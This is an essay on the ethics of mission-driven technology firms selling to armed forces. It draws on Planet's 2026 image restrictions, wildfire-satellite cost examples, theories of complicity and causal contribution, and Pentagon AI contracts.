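Planet says in its quarterly filing of June 2026, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, that it exists "to use space to help life on Earth" by making global change visible. It had revenue of $94.2 million in the three months to April. Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026) puts commercial sales at $17 million and sales to civil government at $16 million, which leaves about $61 million, or 65%, for defence and intelligence.

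In March 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, journalists used satellite images, many of them from Planet, to check governments' claims. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that several news organisations used such images to show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the region by four days, and soon afterwards by fourteen. On 4 April it said it would withhold them indefinitely, as the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do (Shakil, Reuters, 2026). By July it had lifted the restrictions, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

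Planet said it held back the images because hostile forces might use them to target soldiers and civilians. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved that problem, and guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. Will Marshall, Planet's chief executive, replied to critics that the company's "core customers" had kept immediate access and that the hold was about publication. But reporters had to ask for images case by case, which was a retreat for a company whose purpose is to make change visible.

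It is harder to show that defence revenue caused the retreat. Every American satellite operator needs a federal licence that lets the government order it to withhold images, so officials could have put pressure on a firm with no military customers. In March, The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Planet and its competitor Vantor both denied acting on a government order. They may have been worried about soldiers or about their contracts, and outsiders cannot tell which from the companies' behaviour.

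A military customer can also crowd out civilians simply by paying. In October 2001, CJR notes, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. Because of such episodes, Bill Greer, who worked for Vantor when it was called Maxar, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers. His non-profit, Common Space, won't take money from any government for it and still has to raise the funds elsewhere.

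Defence revenue has changed what Planet makes, sometimes in ways that may also help civilian customers. Altagrove describes two services, one for monitoring the globe and one for tracking ships, that Planet developed because defence and intelligence customers wanted them. Planet's finance chief says these services are now leading to commercial uses, such as detecting economic change. Planet has also begun building satellites for the Swedish armed forces under a contract worth about $100 million. Meanwhile, its commercial revenue grew by 20%, helped by work with farm-machinery makers.

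Muon Space is an even closer test, because it builds FireSat, a group of satellites that detect wildfires, for a non-profit called Earth Fire Alliance. Erwin (2025), in *Muon Space to develop sensor payload for missile defense satellites*, reported a $1.9 million contract to adapt the firm's heat sensors to detect missiles. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, has awarded it $44.6 million for work that builds on FireSat and will also supply the military with cloud and weather images. Muon Space describes one military project as turning FireSat's design into "a dual-use variant". The firm has still put the first three operational FireSat satellites into orbit, so military work has changed its designs without stopping the mission. But with only three in orbit it is early to judge, and the mission will come under pressure if fire agencies and missile-detection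 customers ever need the same engineers at the same time.

### How much harm a mission can outweigh

A good mission can decide whether a military sale is justified only when the sale carries some risk of contributing to harm and would not be worth that risk for profit alone. Some sales are too harmful for any mission to excuse. A wildfire firm could not justify funding its satellites by laundering money for a drug cartel or arming a regime that tortures people. Other sales need no mission to excuse them, such as selling an army weather forecasts for its rescue helicopters.

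The doctrine of double effect helps to explain why, because it is stricter about harm intended as a means than about harm merely foreseen. A traditional version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires that the act itself be good or at least neutral, and that the person achieve the good without the harm if possible.

Suppose a firm sells an army pictures of a border region and spends the money on monitoring forests. The forests benefit just as much if the army never fires a shot, so nobody's death is a means to the firm's end. Now suppose the army renews the contract only if the pictures lead to successful strikes. The founders will start to hope for strikes, and they can no longer say they merely foresee the strikes.

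A firm might train its sensors to find people hiding under trees while hoping that the army will capture them alive. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed that harming people is harder to justify when one deliberately involves them in one's plans, even if injuring them is not part of the plan. On his view, this firm would need a stronger justification than a firm that sold the army a general map, because it designed its product around the people at risk.

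A firm must achieve the good without the harm if it can, so it must look for a less troubling customer than the military. A founder who never tried selling to insurers, for example, has a weak defence in saying that the company needed the money.

A supplier also has to decide which benefits count. A general deciding whether to bomb a bridge is not allowed to count a hospital funded by the bomb-maker's taxes as part of the military advantage. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would tell the supplier to count everything, including the fire warnings its satellites provide. But the people who benefit from those warnings are usually not the people the satellites watch for the military, and someone who loses her home to an air strike could reasonably object that she never agreed to bear that loss for the sake of another country's forests.

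### Dirty hands

A founder may concede that a sale is wrong and still think he ought to make it. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) calls this the problem of dirty hands. Walzer imagines a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local party boss. He thinks that if enough is at stake, the candidate should make the deal, but that the candidate does wrong in making it and should believe himself guilty. In Walzer's other example, a newly elected leader who has always condemned torture orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings.

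Many philosophers think the idea of dirty hands makes no sense, since an act cannot be both what one ought to do and wrong. Even if it does make sense, it fits a company badly. Walzer's politicians act for people who chose them and depend on them. He thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions that might force us to do terrible things. A founder whose company detects wildfires has that right too, since nobody elected him to do that work. An important job also does not justify every means of doing it. *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture the debtor.

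Walzer later became much stricter, and allowed dirty hands only when the survival of a whole community is at stake. A company's bankruptcy falls far short of that standard. A country facing destruction might meet it, but then the reason to supply that country would be its survival, not the company's mission.

The political scientist Jennifer Rubenstein describes a situation that resembles a supplier's more closely. Aid agencies working in refugee camps in the Congo found that armed groups were exploiting their food and medicine. If the agencies left, they would abandon people in need, but by staying they contributed to violence they did not intend. Rubenstein calls this having spattered hands, because the dirt comes from other people's actions. A technology firm likewise does not fire the missiles. But the aid agencies were not selling to the armed groups, and a firm that chooses an army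 as its customer bears more responsibility than one whose product an army steals.

Two points from this debate do apply to companies. Walzer's candidate might refuse the deal because he fears that such bargains will later keep him from doing what he sought office to do, and a founder has the same reason to ask whether the company's mission will survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone who pleads necessity should try to change the circumstances that created it. A firm that takes an army's money out of necessity should therefore use some of it to become less dependent on the army, for instance by finding enough civilian customers to do without it when the contract ends.

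### Selling for influence

Some executives say that their firm can make an army more careful by working with it. This argument has premises of its own:

- A careful firm would make the army's use of the technology less harmful.
- Supplying the army gives the firm the power to do so.
- The firm could not achieve as much from outside, by lobbying for better laws or publishing safety research.
- The improvement outweighs whatever the firm adds to the army's capacity to do wrong.
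- The firm will still press for restraint when the army is paying it.

A supplier has the most control before it delivers anything. The engineers who write targeting software decide whether an operator sees "tank" or "tank, 60% likely", and whether the system keeps a record that an investigator could read later. Choices like these could save lives without anyone having to persuade a general, but they depend on the army accepting the design and leaving the warnings on.

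Evidence of influence after delivery is weaker. Microsoft withdrew some services from Israel's defence ministry, which shows that a supplier can stop taking part but not that the ministry changed its conduct. Anthropic has cited its founding purpose to explain its military work, but when it fell out with the Pentagon over limits on use, the department began moving its classified work to other suppliers. Planet kept a way to release images in the public interest, but in that episode the government visibly changed what the company did, and there is no comparable sign that the company influenced the government.

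The philosopher Victor Tadros has defended a more extreme version of this idea, that a person may join a war she knows to be unjust in order to make it less brutal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says one recruit is unlikely to achieve enough to make up for the wrongs she would have to commit, especially under military discipline. A large supplier is in a better position because it is not under military command and can leave. But its product, unlike one reluctant soldier, may also make the unjust war easier to win.

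Executives who justify military sales by both the revenue and the influence they bring have a further problem, because depending on the revenue weakens the influence. An army has reason to listen to a supplier that can leave and would be hard to replace. If the contract is large enough to rescue the firm's mission, the firm cannot easily leave, and the army knows it. Investors who have valued the firm on its defence sales will make leaving harder still.

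### A wildfire firm and an army

A hypothetical firm sells wildfire alerts to forest agencies for $30 million a year. This pays for six satellites, which each cost $5 million a year to build, launch and run. Each satellite saves two lives a year through earlier warnings if it spends all its working time on forests. An army offers the firm $20 million a year, which would be 40% of its new revenue and would pay for four more satellites. As an alternative to the army contract, a group of insurers would pay $15 million for fire data.

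| What the firm does | Satellites | Equivalent number watching forests full-time | Lives saved a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes no new customer | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Sells to the army, which uses only spare time | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sells to the army, which takes 30% of all imaging time | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Sells to the army, which takes 40% of all imaging time | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Sells to the insurers | 9 | 9 | 18 |

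The army's contract could save eight extra lives a year, but only if its images don't take imaging time away from the foresters, for example because the satellites take them while passing over deserts. If the army provides 40% of the revenue and uses 40% of the imaging time, the firm has added a second business and the forests gain nothing. Military money helps a civilian mission when the firm has spare capacity, when it can sell the same image twice, or when larger orders make each satellite cheaper, as they did with chips.

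The army's contract saves at most two more lives than the insurers' offer. Once the army wants more than a tenth of the imaging time, the insurers' offer is better for the forests as well as less troubling. If there were no insurers and the firm would otherwise go bankrupt, the army's contract could save all twenty lives. But the founder should check whether a forest agency would buy the satellites from the bankrupt firm and keep them running.

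How the army uses the images matters more than any of this. If it wants to spot fires near its bases, the firm can accept whenever the sale is profitable enough. If it wants warning of missile launches, the firm can probably also accept, unless the buyer is an outlaw state that would feel freer to attack its neighbours if it were better defended. If the army is repelling an invasion and wants to find tanks, the argument from security already permits the sale, even without the benefit to forests.

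Suppose instead that the army is driving villagers off their land and wants to find their campfires at night. If the images led to five deaths a year, the firm might still save three more people than it helped to kill. It should still refuse, because it would be selling the army the villagers' locations, and saving people from fires does not entitle anyone to help murder others.

More often the firm will not know what the army is going to do. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the army will fight an unjust war in which the images lead to 100 wrongful deaths. That averages ten deaths a year against at most eight lives saved, so the firm should refuse even if it gives killing no more weight than letting die. If the chance is 1%, the average falls to one death a year. A cautious firm might refuse to take that risk for profit but reasonably take it to save eight lives, so in this case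 the mission changes the verdict, unless the insurers would offer nearly as much without the risk.

If the firm had the right to stop supplying within a month of such a war starting, and used it, the average would fall from ten deaths a year to less than one, even with a 10% chance of war. But the firm would then have ten satellites costing $50 million a year and only $30 million in revenue. To be free to stop, it would need about $20 million in the bank to cover a year of looking for other customers, which is everything the army pays in the first year. A founder who spends that money on satellites straight away should do the calculation as if the firm had no right to stop.

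## How closely a supplier is tied to what the buyer does

In the wildfire example, the images sold to the army could lead directly to deaths. Most of what armed forces buy is less directly connected to killing, and a company that sells payroll software to an army fighting an unjust war may ask what the war has to do with it. The answer depends on complicity, which is moral responsibility for knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong.

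### What complicity is

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, of the aid agency Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that someone is complicit if they voluntarily do something they know contributes to another person's act, and they know that act is wrong. They count as knowing these things if they could and should have found them out. They need not want the wrong to happen, so a firm that sells maps to an army can be complicit in a massacre even if the massacre horrifies everyone who works there.

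If a company's own employee flies the drone that bombs a market, the company itself commits the wrong. If its engineers and the army's officers plan the raid together and each carry out part of it, they commit the wrong jointly. In a 2017 summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin call such partners co-principals and hold each fully responsible for the result. An oil company that earns more because a war has raised the price of oil merely profits from the war. It is not complicit unless it also helped the war along, even if people object to its profits.

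It can be hard to tell whether a software supplier is only helping the buyer or joining in what the buyer does. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, says that a researcher who improves facial recognition contributes to later abuses but may not be to blame for them. He counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The consultants certainly deserve more blame than the researcher. But they are co-principals only if they adopted the regime's plan as their own, and they probably did not if they would have been just as happy to install the database in a hospital.

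### What makes complicity worse

Lepora and Goodin think that blame for complicity depends on four factors:

- How bad the wrong is.
- How far the contributor is responsible for contributing, which depends on whether they acted freely and what they knew.
- How much the contribution matters.
- How far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Reagle gives their formula as:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

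A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame, because responsibility appears in both terms of the formula. A firm can be to blame even if it doesn't share its customer's purpose, because the first term doesn't depend on purpose. The second term is odd because sharing someone's purpose adds as much blame for a petty theft as for a massacre. The formula is a useful reminder of what to ask, but it can't be expected to produce a number.

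The formula uses how bad the wrong is, not how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. In one of Lepora and Goodin's cases, Jim shoots a woman because Sam has threatened to kill Jim's wife if he refuses. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. A supplier therefore can't excuse itself by pointing out that the soldiers who misused its product were frightened conscripts.

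A contribution to a wrong counts for more if the wrong couldn't easily have happened without it. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution, whereas a back-up assassin is needed only if the first one fails. A contribution also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of events, if the contributor can't undo it, or if the contributor helped make the plan.

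Lepora and Goodin don't think every complicit act is wrong all things considered. An aid agency that supplies a warlord may be choosing the lesser evil if people would otherwise starve. But they think the agency should admit it contributed to wrongdoing instead of pleading good intentions. A supplier could likewise be right to sell to a mostly just army even if the sale makes it complicit in some of the army's wrongs.

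### Three levels of involvement

Companies that write human rights policies usually use a different scheme, set out in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The Principles are not legally binding in themselves, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them as a standard for every business. They distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship.

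A UN guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), gives examples of three ways a company can be involved in harm. A factory that exposes its workers to danger without safety equipment causes harm. An internet company that gives a government data about its users may contribute to harm if the government uses the data to hunt down dissidents. A maker of medical scanners is directly linked to harm if clinics use the scanners to identify and abort female foetuses. The scanner maker supplies a general product that others misuse, while the internet company supplies the information that the persecutors need.

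| Level of involvement | What the Principles ask of the firm |
| --- | --- |
| Causing | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
| Contributing | Stop contributing, use any influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help to put it right |
| Directly linked | Use any influence to reduce the harm, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider leaving if that fails |

A firm that sells only a general tool will often be directly linked to its customer's abuses without contributing to them. Such a firm doesn't have to compensate the victims, but it must still try to change what the customer does, and consider ending the relationship if it can't. Many executives who describe their product as a general tool seem to believe that there is nothing more to discuss.

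The guide also says that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset, so a firm can't cancel harm in one place by doing good in another.

The UN uses the word "complicity" more loosely than Lepora and Goodin do, noting that the public may call a firm complicit merely because it seems to benefit from an abuse. The usual standard in international criminal law covers only knowing help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on a crime. A firm can therefore be morally complicit without having committed a crime, and its reputation can suffer badly even if it has done neither.

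These rules may apply to technology firms as well as arms makers. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* includes cloud services and operating systems in that sector if armed forces may use them with weapons. The group wants all these businesses to investigate how customers might use their products, even when a government has approved the export. It found that arms companies still largely fail to do this, and that many cite the government's approval instead.

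### Guns and food

An army needs food as much as it needs ammunition, and Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, asks what this implies for the civilians who supply either. Many people hold that munitions workers take part in the war but ration workers do not, because soldiers would have to eat even in peacetime. Philosophers call this the functionalist view, since it classifies contributions by whether they serve a military function or the soldiers' welfare.

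Fabre rejects it. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) reports her argument that what matters is how far a civilian is causally and morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that soldiers pose less of a threat without food or medical care. She thinks each person's own contribution must be significant enough, and that tightening the screws on a tank engine or designing a tiny part of a gun doesn't reach that threshold. Driving a truckload of munitions to the troops might reach it, but so might driving a truckload of protective clothing. Taking overall responsibility for negotiating a factory's sales contracts with the army might also reach it, which is relevant to anyone who sells software to an army.

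The functionalist view is right that food and medicine meet needs soldiers have as human beings, and that a wounded man has a claim to treatment even if he was fighting for an aggressor. That claim gives a doctor a reason to treat him, but it doesn't reduce what the treatment contributes to the war once he is back at the front. Technology companies can rarely appeal to the same reason, because nobody has a human need for cloud storage. It mostly doesn't cover running the army's email, for example, though it does cover running the records of a military hospital.

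### Whether remote contributions count for little

Several philosophers agree with Fabre that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to justify attacking them. Jeff McMahan says that an army medic's contribution is too remote to count as an act of war. Seth Lazar thinks very few civilians are responsible enough for unjust threats to be legitimate targets, but he also sees a dilemma for anyone who bases the right to kill on responsibility. A threshold high enough to spare most civilians will also spare most soldiers, since many soldiers do little in a war, while one low enough to include most soldiers will include most civilians.

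This debate is about who is liable to attack, meaning who has lost the right not to be harmed in defence of someone else. It is not directly about how much blame people deserve for what they sold, but the participants have had to work out what makes a contribution large or small, which suppliers also need to know.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore proposes that a cause loses strength with each event between it and its effect. Beebee and Kaiserman object that nobody can count the events, because one can always divide them more finely. They also give a counterexample in which someone lights a bomb under a house, and the fuse burns so slowly that the bomb explodes days later and kills the occupant. In another version the fuse goes out, but seconds later lightning sets off the bomb. The person who lit the fuse contributes more to the death in the first version, although more time passes. Similarly,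 software that an army bought five years before a war and used exactly as intended may contribute more than something it bought last week.

Beebee and Kaiserman propose to measure contributions by probability. Suppose that a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. One asks how likely the crash was given each cause, with everything else in the circumstances held fixed, and then compares the answers:

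Contribution of drunkenness = P(crash given drunkenness) ÷ [P(crash given drunkenness) + P(crash given rain)]

If the driver was very drunk and the rain was light, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2. The drunkenness then contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82%, and the rain the other 18%. In a violent storm with a tipsy driver, the shares could be reversed.

On this account, Fabre's screws may matter a lot. If anyone could have tightened the screw and several inspectors checked it, the tank would almost certainly have worked anyway, so the worker contributed little. But if the tank depended on that screw and only one specialist could have noticed it was loose, the specialist may have contributed a lot, perhaps more than a munitions driver whom dozens of others would have replaced. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that no neat line separates military contributions from welfare ones, or even screw-tighteners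 from munitions drivers.

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that nothing can be more of a cause than something else in a sense that affects moral responsibility. One can rank causes by how close each came to being necessary for the effect or to being sufficient for it, and the two rankings can conflict. Beebee and Kaiserman reply that there may be two kinds of causal contribution, both of which matter. If Sartorio is right, a supplier can't reduce its blame by describing itself as a small cause, and would have to rely on what it knew and intended.

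### From liability to blame

Someone can be to blame without being liable to attack. In Beebee and Kaiserman's example, a man carelessly starts a forest fire that others put out, and lightning later starts another that threatens someone's life. Nobody may use the man as a shield against the second fire, however blameworthy he was, because he did not cause it. Similarly, an engineer whose code helped an unjust air force may deserve serious criticism, but it would still be monstrous to bomb her office.

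Lazar's dilemma is much weaker when applied to blame. A theory of liability needs a threshold because killing is all or nothing, but blame comes in degrees, so a payroll company can be slightly to blame. Someone can accept McMahan's claim that a contribution is too remote to justify killing the contributor and still think she should have declined the contract.

The requirement that a person actually contributed also matters less. Lars Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, points out that many soldiers contribute nothing to their side's war, and argues that liability can't depend on causation because then none of them would be liable. A firm might likewise sell a targeting system to an outlaw state whose generals never manage to install it. Lepora and Goodin can still blame this firm, because they count potential contributions. That seems right for a sale, since a firm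 has to decide based on what is likely when it signs.

A product's category is a poor guide to how much it contributes to what an army does. A firm has to ask how the army will use the product, how badly the army needs it and how hard it would be to replace. Even if a competitor would step in, that doesn't settle whether the firm may sell, because a small contribution to a terrible wrong can still be serious.

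### Four products in one campaign

Suppose an army with a good record begins a bombing campaign that recklessly kills civilians. Four firms had voluntarily supplied it before the campaign. The wrong is equally bad in all four cases, so the firms differ only in the other factors.

| Product | How much it contributes | What the supplier can know | Whether it shares the purpose | Likely UN level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
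| Payroll software | Very little, since it pays cooks and pilots alike and the army could pay them another way | That the army is at war, but nothing about targets | No | Directly linked at most |
| General cloud storage | A little if it holds training manuals, a lot if it holds the footage that pilots use | How much the army stores, but seldom what | No | Directly linked, or contributing if the firm learns of the use and helps to expand it |
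| Language model that summarises intelligence | Possibly a lot, since leaving out one sentence could put a family's house on a target list | That analysts rely on it and how often it makes mistakes, but not which summary led to which strike | It wants faster intelligence, but not reckless bombing | Contributing if the firm adapted the model for this work, otherwise directly linked |
| Custom targeting tool | A lot, since it proposes the targets | How the tool chooses targets and how certain it has to be | It wants the army to hit targets, and shares the wrong if it agrees to ignore civilians | Contributing, or a co-principal if it helped to plan the strikes |

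These ratings would change with the circumstances. An army of mercenaries who leave if they aren't paid might depend more on its payroll system than on any weapon. A custom targeting tool that officers distrust and leave switched off contributes nothing. The order in the table is a reasonable first guess when a firm knows little about its customer, but specific knowledge of the customer should override it.

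A sufficiently bad wrong can also outweigh a supplier's distance from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless campaign has a badness of 100 and the maker of the targeting tool contributes 0.5 with full responsibility, so the first term of the formula is 50. If another army is committing genocide, with a badness of 1,000, a cloud company that knows this and contributes only 0.05 also scores 50. General products are therefore safer than targeting tools to sell to ordinary armies, but not safe to sell to every buyer.

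Of the factors that tie a supplier to what the buyer does, knowledge changes fastest. The cloud company may have had no reason for suspicion when it signed, but once reporters describe what its servers hold, it can no longer plead ignorance if it renews the contract. It then has to investigate, as Microsoft did before withdrawing services from Israel's defence ministry. A firm could try to avoid blame by never asking. Lepora and Goodin's standard of what someone could and should have known is meant to prevent that, but under it a firm is not at fault for missing what it had no way of discovering. Armies keep many secrets from their suppliers, but a firm usually knows this when it signs, so one can still blame it for accepting a contract that would keep it ignorant of a serious risk.

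### What the AI contracts contain

AI developers often present their models as general tools, and part of what they sell to the Pentagon fits that description. More than 1.3 million staff had adopted the department's internal AI portal by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot on the portal to shorten a memo about parking is using much the same product as civilian customers.

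In 2025, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The firms agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, and Biddle described them in September 2026.

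All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the firms to share information with each other. The Pentagon could give the firms data for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on operational missions and threats. The firms would report on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis to see how it might go. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on using it responsibly. The Pentagon hoped this would help refine the models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

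This exchange most weakens the firms' claim that they don't know what the military is doing. A payroll company can truthfully say it has no idea what the army is planning, but a firm that has attended briefings on operational missions knows at least what kind of work its models are for. The exchange also makes the firms' contribution larger, because a model refined on military problems is harder to replace than one anybody can rent. It gives them only a small part in planning, since advising the Pentagon on how to adopt AI is very different from choosing targets.

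Some of the collaboration could reduce harm. The firms agreed to forecast the risks of their future models, and an army that knows when a model is likely to fail may rely on it less. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that firms have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products, and that their forecasts so far have contained little evidence. She would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is a good reason to add outside assessors, but the firms should still disclose the faults they know about.

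The clearest evidence that engineers work alongside the military concerns only OpenAI. An amendment to its contract dated 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, provides for OpenAI to place engineers with the military to help staff set up and use its system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations in particular regions. The Intercept was still waiting for the other firms' equivalent documents, so the lack of them does not show that Google or xAI sends no engineers.

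Another document suggests that the Pentagon wanted a different model as well as extra help. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document describes "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was the department's draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, then retracted this. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI supplied them.

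Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents show close collaboration, but they are weaker evidence that it involves those systems. The government blacked out the descriptions of the products added later, and a clause that lets engineers go to a command doesn't specify what they do there. The contracts therefore don't show that any firm is a co-principal in a wrong.

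*A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the Pentagon as using Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence under the 2025 programme, and separately through Palantir. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike on an Iranian school, he said he did not know. He may have had no way to find out, but a company that supplies a model for intelligence work in wartime can foresee that some of that work will involve choosing targets, even if it never learns which ones.

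A firm that supplies a chatbot for an office portal can therefore fairly say that it only sells a general tool. That description is misleading for the 2025 agreements, under which all four firms promised to help adapt AI to military work. OpenAI says that its signed agreement forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Such limits could reduce the number of wrongs it contributes to, but the project would still be joint development rather than a sale of office software. Placing engineers with the military makes OpenAI even less like the scanner maker in the UN's example. An engineer posted to a regional command during a war may well learn how the command uses the model, and OpenAI could then hardly claim that it had no way to know.

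## The argument that someone else would sell anyway

A firm may accept that an army will do wrong with its product and still think it pointless to refuse the sale, because the army would buy the same thing from a competitor. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. In 2014 Hong Kong's riot police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. People now say much the same about AI. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security firm ImmuniWeb, told TechRound that the Pentagon has ample resources to get the most powerful models from somebody, so it would arguably be better if those models were American.

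### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

- If the firm refuses, another supplier will sell the customer the same capability, just as soon and just as cheaply.
- The customer's victims will therefore be no worse off if the firm sells.
- The sale has no other bad effects.
- A sale that makes nobody worse off is permissible.

A seller can use this argument to defend a past sale or to justify a future one. To defend a past sale, the seller says that it turned out to make no difference. Christensen imagines an exporter who has good evidence that nobody else is offering the weapons an outlaw state wants. He sells them anyway, then discovers that other suppliers had been offering them all along. His sale made no difference, but that doesn't excuse him, because he had good reason to expect that it would. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a village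 with his eyes shut isn't excused because he happens to hit nobody.

A seller can also argue that, judging by what anyone can know beforehand, a sale is unlikely to make a difference. This argument is more respectable, but it takes a lot of evidence. The seller has to know how much its rivals could deliver, when and at what price, and whether their governments might block the export. Christensen would presume that a sale matters until someone shows otherwise, because a buyer usually picks a supplier for being better or cheaper than the rest. Technology firms often provide evidence that their own sales matter. A company whose sales team tells the army that its software is years ahead of the competition cannot easily tell its protesting engineers that a rival would supply something just as good.

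### Jim, the villagers and the jellybeans

If the seller has the evidence, and refusing really would change nothing for the victims, consequentialists find it hard to condemn the sale. An example by the philosopher Bernard Williams suggests that non-consequentialists should take the point seriously too. Jim, a traveller, comes across a soldier who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare the other nineteen if Jim shoots one.

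Many people who think it wrong to kill one person to save several others still think that Jim may shoot one villager to save the rest. They would not let him save the villagers by killing someone from the next village, whom the soldier had no plans to harm. Christensen infers that it matters to them that the villager Jim shoots would have died anyway.

But Jim also saves nineteen people, and a firm that takes a competitor's place saves nobody. Victor Tadros therefore changes the story so that the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans, which would otherwise go to waste, to do it for him. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, and Jim gets the jellybeans, yet Tadros thinks it is "surely wrong" for Jim to kill him. If Tadros is right, an act can be wrong even though it leaves nobody worse off, and the argument's last premise is false.

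Christensen notes that Jim, unlike most arms dealers, has to kill the villager to earn his jellybeans. A dealer would be just as rich if rebels blew up the weapons the day after delivery. But the example still works if Jim's profit doesn't depend on a death. Suppose Jim keeps a shop, and the soldier comes in for a bullet and explains what it is for. The shop next door sells the same bullets at the same price. Jim would make his money even if the bullet were never fired, but most people would still want him to refuse the sale.

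A consequentialist can try to explain this reaction away. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover argues that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. Because we admire people who refuse to take part in evil, he says, we wrongly infer that they always choose correctly. On this view, the shopkeeper reveals a nasty character but does no harm.

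Glover also criticises what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies might come into the world, but not through him. If Jim refuses to shoot in Williams's original story, he avoids killing anyone himself, but nineteen people die whom he could have saved. That is a serious objection to the principle when refusing leads to deaths, but it does not apply to the shopkeeper. If his sale makes no difference to the villager, neither does his refusal, and he loses only the price of a bullet. A firm that argues that its sale makes no difference is in the same position, because its argument implies that only the firm would lose by refusing.

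Christensen sketches another reason to refuse, which is that the seller exploits the victims. They are unlucky that they live under a brutal regime and that several firms are willing to arm it, and the seller treats this bad luck as a business opportunity. A funeral director also earns money from other people's misfortune, but does so by making it easier to bear. The argument explains well why the profit is ugly, but it explains less well why selling at cost would be wrong, and it does not apply to a firm that arms the victims of an invasion.

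### Contributions too small to notice

Glover distinguishes the excuse that somebody else would do it from the similar excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. He answers the second with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples. They notice that each lunch consists of a hundred baked beans, and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). The villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each of them does a hundredth of it.

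*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) supports that verdict with a proof. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine zaps a victim at a level equal to the number of hands raised. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim cannot tell any level from the next. It seems to follow that raising one more hand never makes the victim worse off and is therefore permissible.

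A lottery could set the level instead. Lottery A gives an equal chance of every level from 0 to 999, and lottery B gives an equal chance of every level from 1 to 1,000, so B is A with each result one level higher. If one extra level never makes the victim worse off, then swapping A for B never does either, and the swap is permissible.

Yet both lotteries include every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort, while B has the same chance of the worst discomfort the machine can cause. B is obviously worse, and it would be wrong to inflict it on the victim instead of A. So either some single step up does make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even if it is guaranteed to make nobody worse off.

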